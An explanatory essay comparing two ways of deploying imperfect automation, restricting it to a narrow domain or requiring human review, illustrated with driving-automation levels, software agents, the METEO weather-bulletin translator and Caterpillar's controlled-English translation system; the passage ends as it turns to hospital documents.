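# Restricting Scope or Requiring Human Review: Two Ways to Deploy Systems Not Yet Trusted in General Use

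## The two strategies and what each one assumes

Many automated systems work well in some conditions and badly in others. An organisation that wants to use such a system before it works everywhere can either confine it to the conditions it handles well or let it run more widely while a person checks what it does. This choice comes up wherever people hand skilled work to machines, including in translation, driving, medicine and the software agents that now carry out multi-step tasks on a user's computer. Around 1960, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was already arguing that machine translation of unrestricted text could not reach high quality without a human editor.

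Suppose a car feature for traffic jams reliably holds the lane and follows the vehicle ahead in slow, dense traffic. Then a truck sheds debris onto the road, a situation the feature's designers did not build it for. *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's slide presentation on a joint project of six carmakers, works through this event for three versions of the feature. In the first, the driver watches the road the whole time and steers around the debris, so the software doesn't need to detect it. The second lets the driver stop watching, so the software has to detect that it is approaching the limit of what it can handle, early enough for the driver to take over. The third and most automated version must also find a safe place to stop by itself. The versions differ in who or what has to detect that the easy conditions have ended, so a passenger in ordinary traffic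 might not be able to tell them apart.

### Restricting the system

An operating domain is the set of inputs, places, conditions or actions within which a system may work. In the vehicle industry, the operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed a driving feature. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE International, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. For a software agent, the domain consists mostly of actions, such as reading or changing particular files.

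Scope enforcement is whatever keeps the system inside its domain. It can be as weak as a warning in the owner's manual or as strong as software that prevents the system from switching on away from a motorway. The leak rate is the share of out-of-domain cases that the system handles despite enforcement. A fallback is what happens when the system isn't allowed to handle a case. For example, a person handles it instead, or the machine stops safely.

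This strategy works only if someone can describe the safe cases in advance, which is harder than drawing a line on a map. Cho (2020), in the MIT thesis *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, found no clear standard or systematic process for determining a driving system's domain, and proposed defining it by risk. The engineer identifies the conditions that matter, treats each as a dimension, and marks off the region where the risk from the system's failures is acceptable. Cho tried the method on a simple collision-avoidance system, which is a much easier subject than a self-driving car. An ISO standard that iTeh Standards lists as *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* now sets out a taxonomy and a format for describing such a domain. A common format makes domains easier to compare, but developers still have to work out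 where the risk stops being acceptable.

The description must also match conditions as they arise. SAE International points out that a driving feature works as designed only when every variable in its domain meets the design criteria, so at night even a well-marked, dry, empty motorway is outside the domain of a daylight-only feature. Someone or something must keep checking the conditions. Cho lists three ways drivers fail to do this: they cannot observe the condition that matters, they could observe it but do not, or they do not know the domain's limits. Even a careful driver cannot judge some limits. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, asks how faded lane paint may be before a camera can no longer track it, and how a driver is supposed to know when the paint is too faded. Computers do not recognise their own limits by default either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),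 which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for handing the case over.

Recognising the boundary achieves little unless something then stops the system. Koopman attributes many severe crashes to drivers who left a feature engaged outside its domain. Koopman says some of these drivers do not understand the limits, some assume that a feature known for safety would enforce its own limits, and some have driven outside the domain before without trouble and concluded that the manufacturer was overcautious. Koopman proposes that the car enforce the domain automatically, which seems right wherever the car can measure the relevant condition better than the driver.

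The last requirement is a working fallback, which a system may lack even if it performs well inside its domain. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions. Software that can do all the driving in a traffic jam may still be unable to bring the car to a safe stop when the jam ends. For driverless vehicles the fallback can be modest. *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that leaves its domain, drives to a nearby roadside parking area and waits for instructions. In an office the fallback is usually an employee. EDPS describes a welfare system that ought to pass an application to a caseworker when the applicant's income records conflict. The caseworker then handles the application from the start, because the system has produced no answer to review.

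### Having a person check

A human reviewer is a person who must approve, monitor or correct the system's output before it can do harm. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices and stops in time. Review takes three forms, depending on when the reviewer acts.

When approval is required, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree before taking it. The person may have to approve every step or only the serious ones. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount as examples of steps that might need human approval.

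A person monitoring a system watches while it works and steps in when something goes wrong, as a driver does with a car that steers itself. If a reviewer who must approve each action does nothing, the work stops, but a self-steering car may well keep going if its driver falls asleep.

Correction happens after the system produces its output but before anyone relies on it. The standard example is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine translation before publication. Unlike correction, an audit weeks later protects people from the errors it finds only if someone can still undo them, though it can help prevent future errors.

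All three forms depend on the reviewer's attention, which is their least dependable part. People monitor an automated system less closely when it is usually right, a tendency called automation complacency. In Koopman's example, a driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will stay ready to brake at every one, but after 999 correct stops hardly anyone will be ready when the car runs the thousandth. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that novices and experts alike became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not overcome it.

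Approval fatigue is a similar problem for reviewers who must approve or reject each request. They approve requests without reading them because there are too many and nearly all are harmless. Both problems get worse as errors become rarer, so improving the system can reduce the share of errors that people catch as well as the number of errors. Whether the public ends up safer depends on which effect is larger.

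An attentive reviewer must also be able to see the error. Bad output often looks like good output, and the reviewer may have less information about the case than the system appears to have. In a passage that EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that an organisation installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Her conclusion applies best where the reviewer has no independent way of knowing the right answer. It is too strong as a general rule, since a translator can spot a mistranslated sentence without being able to translate faster than the machine. Adding an explanation to the output may not help, since EDPS cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came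 with a simple, readable explanation.

Human review also depends on the reviewer having enough time to respond. A reader correcting a document can reread a paragraph, but a driver has only as long as road conditions allow. Koopman puts the best-case delay between a visible hazard and the start of a person's response at a fraction of a second, but a complex situation that requires thought can take tens of seconds. Automated driving can go from normal to a fatal crash in less time than that.

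Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse and a working way to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into support categories. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. Incentives can have the same effect. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, performance targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them. Reviewers in both cases had much more time than a driver does, but the extra time made little difference.

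### Supervision and domain are separate specifications

The driving industry has the most developed vocabulary for combining the two strategies. SAE International sorts driving features into six levels by what the system does and what a person still has to do.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
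| 1: driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person who responds to an alert | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the driver must supervise throughout, no matter how many manoeuvres the car can perform. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to supervise, but the car drives itself only inside a limited domain.

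SAE International's standard calls the division of roles "orthogonal" to the conditions in which the system performs its role, meaning that designers can vary one without varying the other. SAE International therefore warns against reading the table as a single scale from human control to machine control. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must include both its level and its domain, a pair the standard calls a usage specification. "Level 4" alone could refer to an airport shuttle on a fenced track or to a taxi in city traffic. A manufacturer may also limit the domain for business reasons such as revenue and risk management, so the domain's size doesn't depend only on technical ability.

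The table does not show how the levels differ in enforcement. Features at Levels 1 to 4 all have limited domains, but the standard describes only those at Levels 3 and 4 as designed to monitor and enforce their own limits. At Level 2, the driver may have to supervise the car and also judge whether it should be driving there, so a driver who stops paying attention fails at both jobs.

The levels also describe how designers intended a system to be used, which is not always how people use it. A driver who ignores the road while using a supervised feature still counts as the driver under the standard. So a Level 2 label shows whose attention the design depends on, but not whether that person is watching the road.

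Software agents have the same two dimensions. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to act. Autonomy depends partly on how closely people are involved. A restricted programming agent might search and read any file without asking but be unable to change them. Another might be allowed to browse the web and modify files, but only after a person reviews and approves each step. An organisation can also combine restriction and review by letting an agent see only a list of files and making it ask before it opens any of them.

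Dayos, a business automation software company described in IMDA's framework, combines the two strategies within a single job. It uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests, and sorted the types of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 percent, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. The account reports savings on software licences but no error rates, so it is better evidence that the combination is practical than that it is safe.

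### Why the strategies compete

If the two are independent, an organisation could adopt both everywhere, but it usually doesn't, mainly because both add expense and delay. A system with a narrow domain handles fewer cases, and the rest go to a fallback that may be slow or expensive. Enforcing the domain also costs money. The version of the traffic-jam feature that lets the driver look away needs sensing that can recognise an approaching limit, which the supervised version can do without. Review adds wages and delays. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that requiring it can cause alert fatigue. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses and asks for more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the risk is high.

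An organisation that has one safeguard has a reason to cut back on the other. This is sometimes sensible, since few people would want an engineer to approve every password reset when staff can easily reverse a mistake. It becomes a problem when an organisation leaves out one safeguard because it has the other, but hasn't checked that the one it has works. EDPS objects to organisations that treat human oversight as a safety net for defective systems, and expects that they will neglect testing because they assume a person will catch any errors.

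Regulation can strengthen the incentive. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in the United States, where many state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A manufacturer can therefore avoid those laws by naming a human supervisor and presenting a very capable driving system as Level 2, even if the supervisor sits in a remote office watching ten vehicles at once. The substitution also works in reverse, because a limited domain allows a Level 4 operator to do without a driver. With no driver who might notice a leak, the operator needs the domain's description, its enforcement and the fallback all to be good enough on their own.

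## Canadian weather bulletins: translation in a naturally narrow domain

In 1958 about 150 people in the United States were working on machine translation, and many of them hoped to build a program to translate any text as well as a person could. Bar-Hillel toured most of their laboratories that autumn and concluded in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that translation could not be both fully automatic and high quality. Anyone with a practical purpose could accept worse translations, which he thought good enough for many uses, or have a person edit the output.

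Bar-Hillel objected most to a compromise that was popular at the time, a program that always produced one smooth translation even if perhaps one sentence in twenty was wrong. A reader of smooth text has few clues that a sentence is wrong and might act on it. He preferred a program that gave the editor several renderings, or even ungrammatical text, whenever it could not determine the meaning. He wanted any single grammatical sentence it produced to be about as reliable as a qualified translator's.

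### The box in the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey (Bar-Hillel, 1960), builds its argument on one short sentence, "The box was in the pen." In the story it comes from, a boy called John looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. Suppose "pen" can mean either a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to choose between *plume* and *parc*, and any competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice.

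Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words are enough only for a reader who also knows how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. A program that chooses *plume* whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

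His colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and that even people don't store most of what they know. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine, but works this out when it matters. In 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

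He went too far in ruling out every "imaginable" program, since today's language models pick the playpen easily, but he was right about the programs that engineers could build in the following decades. He admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He argued that a service promising human quality would still need an editor if such sentences turned up even occasionally. His argument left room for a program that worked on texts where they were very rare and rejected any sentence it could not fully analyse.

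### METEO and the language of forecasts

By 1973 TAUM, a research group at the Université de Montréal, had an experimental English-to-French program that could handle most of the complexities of English sentences. Kittredge writes in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* that its grammar was still incomplete and already too large for any computer's working memory. The group therefore looked for a more limited kind of text to translate. Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, credits the choice of weather forecasts to a translator in the government's meteorological unit, where the work was so repetitive that few people stayed longer than six months. TAUM delivered the program, METEO, in 1976. It went into daily use in May 1977 for bulletins from Halifax and Toronto, and covered the whole country a year later.

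A sublanguage is the limited vocabulary and grammar that people in one field already use. Canadian forecasters wrote in a telegraphic style without tensed verbs, as in "Fog along the coast this evening." Almost every sentence belonged to one of five types, such as wind speeds or high and low temperatures. A sentence about atmospheric conditions had to contain a head word such as "rain", "sunny" or "cloudiness". A change in the condition, a place and a time could follow, usually in that order. The government did not have to impose a controlled language on its forecasters, because they already followed their own guidelines. Thouin thought that stricter rules meant to make machine translation easier would have been a mistake.

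METEO processed a bulletin in five steps:

1. It read the code on each incoming message and accepted only the types its designers had planned for, such as regional and marine forecasts. Translators handled ice warnings and general synopses themselves.
2. It separated the heading, the list of localities and the forecast sentences, and expanded abbreviations.
3. It looked up each word in a dictionary that gave its French equivalent, its grammatical class and its class of meaning, such as precipitation or time interval. Separate rules dealt with place names, dates, times and temperatures.
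4. It grouped the words into phrases, then joined the phrases into a tree that represented the whole sentence.
5. If the tree was complete, it put the French words in order, made the adjectives agree and applied contractions.

If a word was missing from the dictionary, or a construction was ambiguous or not covered by the grammar, METEO produced no French for that sentence. The English appeared on a translator's terminal, the translator typed the French, and the program reassembled the bulletin and sent it out.

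METEO rejected sentences it couldn't analyse completely, which enforced its scope sentence by sentence without relying on a person to notice the limit. It needed a complete analysis to translate a sentence well, and a failed analysis indicated that the sentence was outside its domain.

*From the Real World to Real Words* (Langlais, Leplus and colleagues) reproduces a forecast from 31 December 2001, when a later version of METEO was in use. The French text is the published version, which a translator may have revised.

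| English | French | What the translation involves |
|---|---|---|
| SUMMARY FORECAST FOR WESTERN QUEBEC | RESUME DES PREVISIONS POUR L'OUEST DU QUEBEC | A stock heading and a place name, which French turns into "the west of Quebec" |
| ISSUED BY ENVIRONMENT CANADA | EMISES PAR ENVIRONNEMENT CANADA | The participle takes a feminine plural ending to agree with PREVISIONS |
| MONTREAL AT 4.30 PM EST MONDAY 31 DECEMBER 2001 | MONTREAL 16H30 HNE LE LUNDI 31 DECEMBRE 2001 | The time changes to the 24-hour clock, and the time zone gets its French abbreviation |
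| FOR TUESDAY 01 JANUARY 2002. | POUR MARDI LE 01 JANVIER 2002. | A date rule |
| VARIABLE CLOUDINESS WITH FLURRIES. | CIEL VARIABLE AVEC AVERSES DE NEIGE. | Literally "variable sky with showers of snow", so a word-for-word version would sound odd |
| HIGH NEAR MINUS 7. | MAX PRES DE MOINS 7. | HIGH can only be a maximum temperature |

The last line shows how the narrow domain removes ambiguity. In a general synopsis, "high" could also mean an area of high pressure, but METEO didn't accept synopses.

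### How much METEO translated, and how well

Accounts of the daily volume differ. Kittredge gives about 30,000 words for a typical day. Thouin says the meteorological unit had 18,000 words a day to translate and submitted about 11,000 of them to METEO. Macklovitch (1984), in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation*, also puts METEO's output at just over 11,000. Kittredge may have been counting all Canadian weather bulletins, since 30,000 words a day comes to about 11 million a year, close to the national total in the same article. By the time Langlais and colleagues wrote, later versions were translating up to 45,000 words a day.

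Sources agree more closely on the share of sentences handed to a translator. Kittredge and Thouin both report that METEO handled about 80 percent of its input unaided, leaving roughly a fifth. Most of these remaining sentences failed because of bad punctuation, spacing or formatting, and many others contained a word missing from the dictionary. Less than 1 percent of a typical text departed from the stereotyped style. Most refusals were therefore false alarms, caused by small errors in ordinary weather prose. They were tolerable because a translator was already on duty and the sentences were short.

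The sources disagree most about revision. Kittredge says METEO's output normally needed no revision and that translators only spot-checked it. Thouin confirms that editing METEO's sentences was not part of the translator's job, but thought translators should be able to reread and correct the sentences it had "successfully" translated. By 1985 they were doing so. In an evaluation that year, Macklovitch compared 1,257 machine-translated sentences from one day with their final versions. Langlais and colleagues report that 11 percent differed, excluding changes that Macklovitch traced to typing errors or omissions in the English. Some of the changes may have been matters of style, so 11 percent isn't an error rate. But it suggests that a complete analysis of a sentence was weaker evidence of a good translation than METEO's early users assumed.

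### Aircraft manuals

In 1976 Canada's federal Translation Bureau asked TAUM to do the same for the maintenance manuals of the CP-140, a patrol aircraft due for delivery in 1980. Unofficial sources put the documentation at 90 million words. The Bureau estimated that four specialist translators would need ten years to translate it, by which time the aircraft would be obsolete.

The new system, TAUM-AVIATION, followed METEO's approach of analysing the whole sentence before translating any of it. TAUM built it from 70,000 words of hydraulics manuals, whose sentences were much harder than METEO's. Macklovitch, who had worked at TAUM, gives the example "Remove fitting and drain plug," which could mean removing both parts, or removing the fitting and then draining the plug. A mechanic knows that plugs aren't drained, but the program had to get this fact from its dictionary, where the entry for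 the verb "drain" listed the kinds of thing that can be drained, such as tanks and reservoirs. TAUM again faced the problem of the box in the pen, and tried to solve it by writing a small encyclopedia of hydraulics.

Other entries needed similar facts. Kittredge explains that "replace" is translated as *remplacer* if its object is an easily replaceable part, such as a filter, and as *remettre en place* (put back) if it isn't, such as a wing. A string of nouns like "wing fold logic tree diagram" can be grouped in many ways, and the program could choose among them only if it had information on how the objects are related.

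TAUM demonstrated the system in 1979, and an independent evaluator tested it in March 1980 on 14,000 words from three sets of manuals. Reviewers scored its translations about 80 percent as high as human ones. But according to Macklovitch, it produced nothing for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries, and Kittredge says it translated only somewhat more than half. Machine translation with human revision cost 18.3 cents a word, against 14.5 cents for human translation and revision of the same text. Revisers took at least twice as long over the machine's version as over a human first draft, partly because they had to translate whatever the machine had left out. Even so, the fully human process took two and a half times as long overall.

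Macklovitch thinks the project could have survived the higher price per word, which the evaluator expected to fall in regular use, but not the expense of expanding the dictionary. One person could add at most 450 terms a year, at about $49 each, so 10,000 new terms would have cost nearly half a million dollars and taken one person 22 years. Keeping an eight-person operating team would have required five to six million words of suitable text a year. The Bureau took an inventory of its work and found that it didn't regularly translate that much text in hydraulics and related fields. After spending more than $2.7 million on machine translation between 1976 and 1980, it dropped the plan in September 1981, and TAUM disbanded for lack of money.

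The Bureau had also tried the opposite strategy, testing three commercial systems that nearly always produced a translation and left a reviser to repair it. All three cost less per word than human translation, though the comparison is loose because the test texts differed. The revisers found the output hard to correct and often retranslated from the English instead. They refused even to rank the three systems for technical accuracy. For this material, systems that rarely refused left the reviser with much of the translation to do, as did refusing too often.

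### Why one domain was narrow enough

Weather bulletins and aircraft manuals are both specialised texts, but weather bulletins were a narrower domain because people had to write down less before a program could recognise nearly every sentence. METEO needed five sentence types and a modest dictionary. Forecasters also repeated themselves constantly, so the same sentence types and dictionary served for each day's bulletins. Langlais and colleagues found that 83 percent of the sentences in one large batch of forecasts had appeared word for word in another.

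Manuals kept introducing new terms and new facts about objects. The Bureau tested TAUM-AVIATION on 5,800 words from the aircraft's electronics manuals and found that the grammar worked better than before, but there were more dictionary problems. The same sentence patterns appeared across subjects, but interpreting them required new knowledge each time.

When the machine left a badly punctuated line in a weather bulletin untranslated, a translator could fix it in moments, but a rejected sentence from a manual needed one of the scarce specialists the system was supposed to relieve. The Bureau concluded that it should choose its sublanguages more carefully. Kittredge suggested stock market reports as a possible middle case.

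### Weather alerts and the return of full review

METEO never covered weather alerts, the most important weather texts. In dangerous conditions, forecasters drop the telegraphic style and write ordinary sentences. Kittredge quotes one from Winnipeg that urged people in the area to be on the lookout for severe weather, and METEO's grammar had no rule for its tensed verb. TAUM could have added rules for such sentences, but the program would have become far larger, with no guarantee of quality. Human translators were still handling the alerts in 2005.

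The Translation Bureau now uses a tool that drafts every alert, and a translator corrects the draft before publication. The Bureau has therefore replaced METEO's refusals with human review of every draft. Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) describes a tool trained only on the team's earlier bulletins and alerts. The service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins in the 2022–23 fiscal year, averaging 55 words each. Translators must finish 90 percent of the most urgent jobs within two minutes.

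The same document sets the tool's drafts beside the translators' corrections. In September 2023 the tool turned Hurricane Lee into *l'ouragan vents*, or "hurricane winds", and kept calling the storm "winds" throughout the bulletin, probably because forecasters often write of snow squalls "in the lee of" a lake, which the tool translates with the French for "under the winds". Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 that a glossary for one field works so well it will hide the rare case in which a word means something else.

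Several of the other errors could have misled the public. A forecaster wrote that the hurricane's timing and location would probably change, but the tool translated this as something probably changing to rain, a stock phrase from ordinary forecasts. Effects "indirectly related" to the hurricane became directly related to it. A warning of hail the size of a toonie, the Canadian two-dollar coin, became a risk of a two-dollar coin. The town of Rainy River, in Ontario, became Saguenay, in Quebec. The translators corrected all of these errors. These examples don't show how often the tool made errors, and the performance of a tool trained only on old bulletins is weak evidence of how current language models would perform.

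Review at this speed relies heavily on one person. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Translating Mother Nature*, a staff profile from March 2025, describes a team of nine translators who cover every hour of the year, usually with one on duty. On 24 December 2022 the team handled a record 440 reports, and the translator on duty processed about 11,000 words in a shift. If the shift lasted eight hours, the translator had to read the original, check the draft and fix it at about 23 words a minute without a break. The profile doesn't report how many errors got through.

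The weather service wants to remove the human step from bulletin translation. Federal rules require it to publish in English and French at the same time, so no one receives a tornado warning until it has been translated. The 2024 request cites this delay, the summer peaks in volume and the cost of round-the-clock staffing. In *Demonstration of a Generative AI Translation Tool Specialized in Meteorological Jargon*, a notice open to suppliers until 29 May 2026, Environment and Climate Change Canada asks for tools that complete translations "WITHOUT human intervention". The notice is a request for information and does not commit the department to anything. Western Standard reported in January that the service had not disclosed how many translators it might replace or how much it might save. The Translation Bureau as a whole is already shrinking. Morrison (2026), in *Union calls out Carney government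 over cuts to translation bureau*, reports a plan to shed 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations.

Speed is a serious argument for issuing alerts without human review, since two minutes matter in a tornado. But alerts have the least predictable wording of anything the service publishes, and their errors can do the most harm. The Government of Canada's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* advises having a professional translator review an AI translation if a mistake could endanger someone's health or safety, as one in a hurricane warning plainly could.

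The 2024 request also asked suppliers how their tools would detect suspicious texts and mark them for validation. This would restore something like METEO's rejection of text it could not parse, but based on an estimated risk of error. A translator could then spend the two minutes on doubtful alerts while routine ones went out without review. If the service instead applied the 2026 definition of automation to every alert, it would need another fallback for doubtful ones, perhaps a standard warning in both languages with details to follow.

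## Technical manuals and medical documents: controlled writing or human correction

Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy machinery, had to create the kind of narrow text that METEO's designers had found already in use. In the mid-1990s, about 150 technical writers in East Peoria, Illinois, produced more than 100,000 new pages of documentation a year. *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents* (Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt, 1996) reports that Caterpillar wanted to translate its documentation into as many as 35 languages. Having people correct a machine's draft of every page in every language could have meant revising 3.5 million pages a year.

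Caterpillar decided to require its writers to use a controlled language, a deliberately restricted version of a language. This was the company's second attempt at one.

The first, Caterpillar Fundamental English, dated from 1972 and had about 850 terms. Mechanics abroad were supposed to learn it in a short course and then read the manuals in English, so nobody would need to translate them. Kamprath, Adolphson and colleagues explain in *Controlled Language for Multilingual Document Production* why the company gave it up in 1982. The vocabulary was too small for high-pressure hydraulics and electronics, turnover among mechanics ran as high as 25 percent, and customers in many countries wanted manuals in their own language. Perhaps most importantly, only human editors enforced the rules. Caterpillar labelled its manuals as compliant when very few were, and many mechanics who had taken the course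 couldn't read them.

### Approved words and approved sentences

In November 1991 Caterpillar began developing a replacement, Caterpillar Technical English, with Carnegie Mellon University and a software company, Carnegie Group. KANT, the university's translation system, would translate what Caterpillar's writers produced. *KANT* (Mitamura, Nyberg and Carbonell, 1994) describes the system as interlingual, meaning it converts each English sentence into a representation of its meaning and generates the other languages from that. One analysis of the English can therefore serve every language, but a mistake in it can also spread to all of them.

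To build the vocabulary, programs searched 50 megabytes of existing manuals and proposed about 120,000 terms. Caterpillar's experts cut these to about 65,000, and the list later grew to around 70,000. The earlier language had only 850, but most of the new terms had only one approved meaning. At the pace of TAUM-AVIATION's dictionary writers, 65,000 terms would have taken one person 144 years. Caterpillar averaged five full-time employees on the project from 1992 to 1997, or about 30 person-years, though its partners also did much of the work. The terms were also easier on average, since most were fixed technical phrases such as "oil pan".

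The developers had hoped to give every word a single meaning for each part of speech, but more than 1,000 terms needed several. "Valve" had seven meanings, depending on the type of valve. "Charge" could mean charging a battery or pressurising a gas cylinder, and a translation might need a different verb for each.

The grammar rules mostly made writers put back words that English lets them leave out. Mitamura and Nyberg (1995), in *Controlled English for Knowledge-Based MT*, give these examples:

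| Construction to avoid | Example | Approved version |
|---|---|---|
| A clause without a subject | When starting the engine | When you start the engine |
| A relative clause without "that" or "which" | the pumps mounted to the pump drive | the pumps that are mounted to the pump drive |
| Two verbs sharing an object | Extend and retract the cylinders | Extend the cylinders and retract the cylinders |
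| A quantity without a noun | Repeat these steps until none are left | Repeat these steps until no bolts are left |
| A verb made of two words | turn on | start |

Readers usually fill such gaps without noticing, but a program has to choose among the possible meanings. Some phrases could mislead a person too. For example, "5 cubic meters of concrete and sand" might mean five cubic metres of a mixture or five of each.

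### How a sentence passes the checker

Caterpillar's writers worked with ClearCheck, a program inside their text editor that tested each sentence against the vocabulary and the grammar. If a word wasn't approved, ClearCheck offered an alternative where it could. If it found no valid analysis of the sentence, the writer had to rewrite it. Suppose a writer combines two of Mitamura and Nyberg's examples into one instruction:

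1. "After installing the gear, secure it with twelve rivets." The opening clause has no subject, so the writer adds "you".
2. "After you install the gear, secure it with twelve rivets." The rules exclude pronouns, so the writer replaces "it" with the noun.
3. "After you install the gear, secure the gear with twelve rivets." The words and the grammar are now acceptable, but the sentence still has two possible meanings. The mechanic might use twelve rivets to secure the gear, or the gear might be one that has twelve rivets.

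ClearCheck then shows the writer both meanings. The writer picks the one in which the rivets are used for securing, and ClearCheck records the choice in a tag that links "with twelve rivets" to "secure". The printed English stays the same, but KANT uses the tag when it translates.

ClearCheck and KANT used the same parser, the component that works out a sentence's structure, so KANT could analyse any sentence that passed ClearCheck. When METEO rejected a sentence, the forecaster had already finished writing, and a translator had to deal with it. At Caterpillar, rejected sentences went back to the author, who was still writing and knew what they were supposed to mean.

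Some sentences passed the checker with the wrong meaning. In "Do not stand directly under a hoist," the writer means "directly" to modify "under a hoist." The rules allowed an adverb to modify only a verb, so the checker took it to modify "stand," and the translation usually followed that wrong analysis. Such sentences never triggered a question to the writer because controlled English allowed only one of their readings. Mitamura and Nyberg were considering having writers confirm the program's analysis of sentences likely to cause this problem.

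### What Caterpillar gained and what it cost

Mitamura and Nyberg tested the effect of the restrictions on about 750 sentences. With a general vocabulary and grammar, the parser found an average of 27.0 analyses per sentence. The restricted versions, together with writers' answers about ambiguous sentences, reduced this to 1.04 and left 95.6 percent of the sentences with a single representation of their meaning. Restricting the vocabulary seemed to help most. The sentences came from a test set the developers used while building the system, so results on new manuals may well have been worse. A single analysis can also be wrong, as the hoist example shows.

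The same paper reports 90 percent accuracy for translation from English to French while the developers were still tuning the system. It describes the evaluation as strict but doesn't say whether the 90 percent refers to words or sentences, which makes a large difference. In *Limitations of Computers as Translation Tools*, Gross calculates that a translation with 90 percent of its words right would have about one error in every line. Gross adds that translators correcting such texts tend to find it easier to start again from the original.

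Much of the extra work fell on the writers. Hayes and colleagues report a "significant productivity hit" without giving a number, and say that Caterpillar considered it acceptable because the writing became more consistent. They also asked two American Caterpillar dealers to compare old and rewritten passages. The dealers preferred the rewritten ones because the sentences were simpler and the lack of pronouns made them easier to skim. Two dealers are a very small sample, but their reaction at least suggests that the restrictions didn't spoil the English.

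Compliance was uneven. New machines sometimes shipped before the terminology staff could approve the names of their parts, so Caterpillar let writers publish without the checker's approval when a term was missing. According to Kamprath and colleagues, this tempted writers to skip the check for the whole text. Caterpillar then added a way to set the missing term aside temporarily and check everything else. The questions about meaning also annoyed writers working on electrical systems, who had to rule out gas cylinders every time they wrote "charge", so the developers used the document's topic to remove irrelevant choices. Some writers still chose the wrong meaning. Kamprath and colleagues don't give a rate for any of these failures.

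They also don't measure how much post-editing remained, though they list "minimal postediting" as one of the system's aims. *Controlled Language for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Mitamura, 1999) reports that by 1999 KANT was in production for French and Spanish, two of the six languages under development three years earlier. *Machine translation and human translation* (Hutchins, 2001), a history of the field, describes Caterpillar's project as the largest then under way to design a translation system for controlled language. It also states that the output of every commercial system still needed revision before publication.

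The human work had moved from correcting translations to restricting the English. Terminology experts had to approve words, trainers to teach the rules, editors to review the finished documents, and writers to answer questions. This made sense for Caterpillar because a writer who settled the meaning of a sentence once could save a correction in every target language. Mitamura accepts that for a company with only a few target languages, post-editing could be cheaper than slowing down the writers.

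The arrangement also required someone senior enough to compare the costs of writing and translation. Hayes and colleagues found that at most companies one department wrote the manuals and another, often marketing, paid for translation. The writers' department had no reason to accept slower work to save another department money.

Diebold, which makes cash machines and security equipment, was testing a looser version. Its checker flagged long sentences and difficult constructions but let authors add new words, and human translators worked from the text using glossaries and stored earlier translations. Hayes and colleagues expected this to cut translation costs by about 25 percent, a smaller potential saving than Caterpillar's. But a writer who broke a rule at Diebold would only make a translator's job harder, while the same lapse at Caterpillar was likely to produce a missing or incorrect translation.

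### Critical text in American hospitals

A hospital has much less control over who writes its documents. Mitamura says controlled language works best when trained people write technical documents every day for translation into many languages. A discharge letter may come from any of hundreds of doctors and nurses, concern one patient, and need translation into one language. A hospital would find it hard to justify making all of them learn a restricted English for such letters. A consent form that a hospital uses for years in a dozen languages is much more like a Caterpillar manual.

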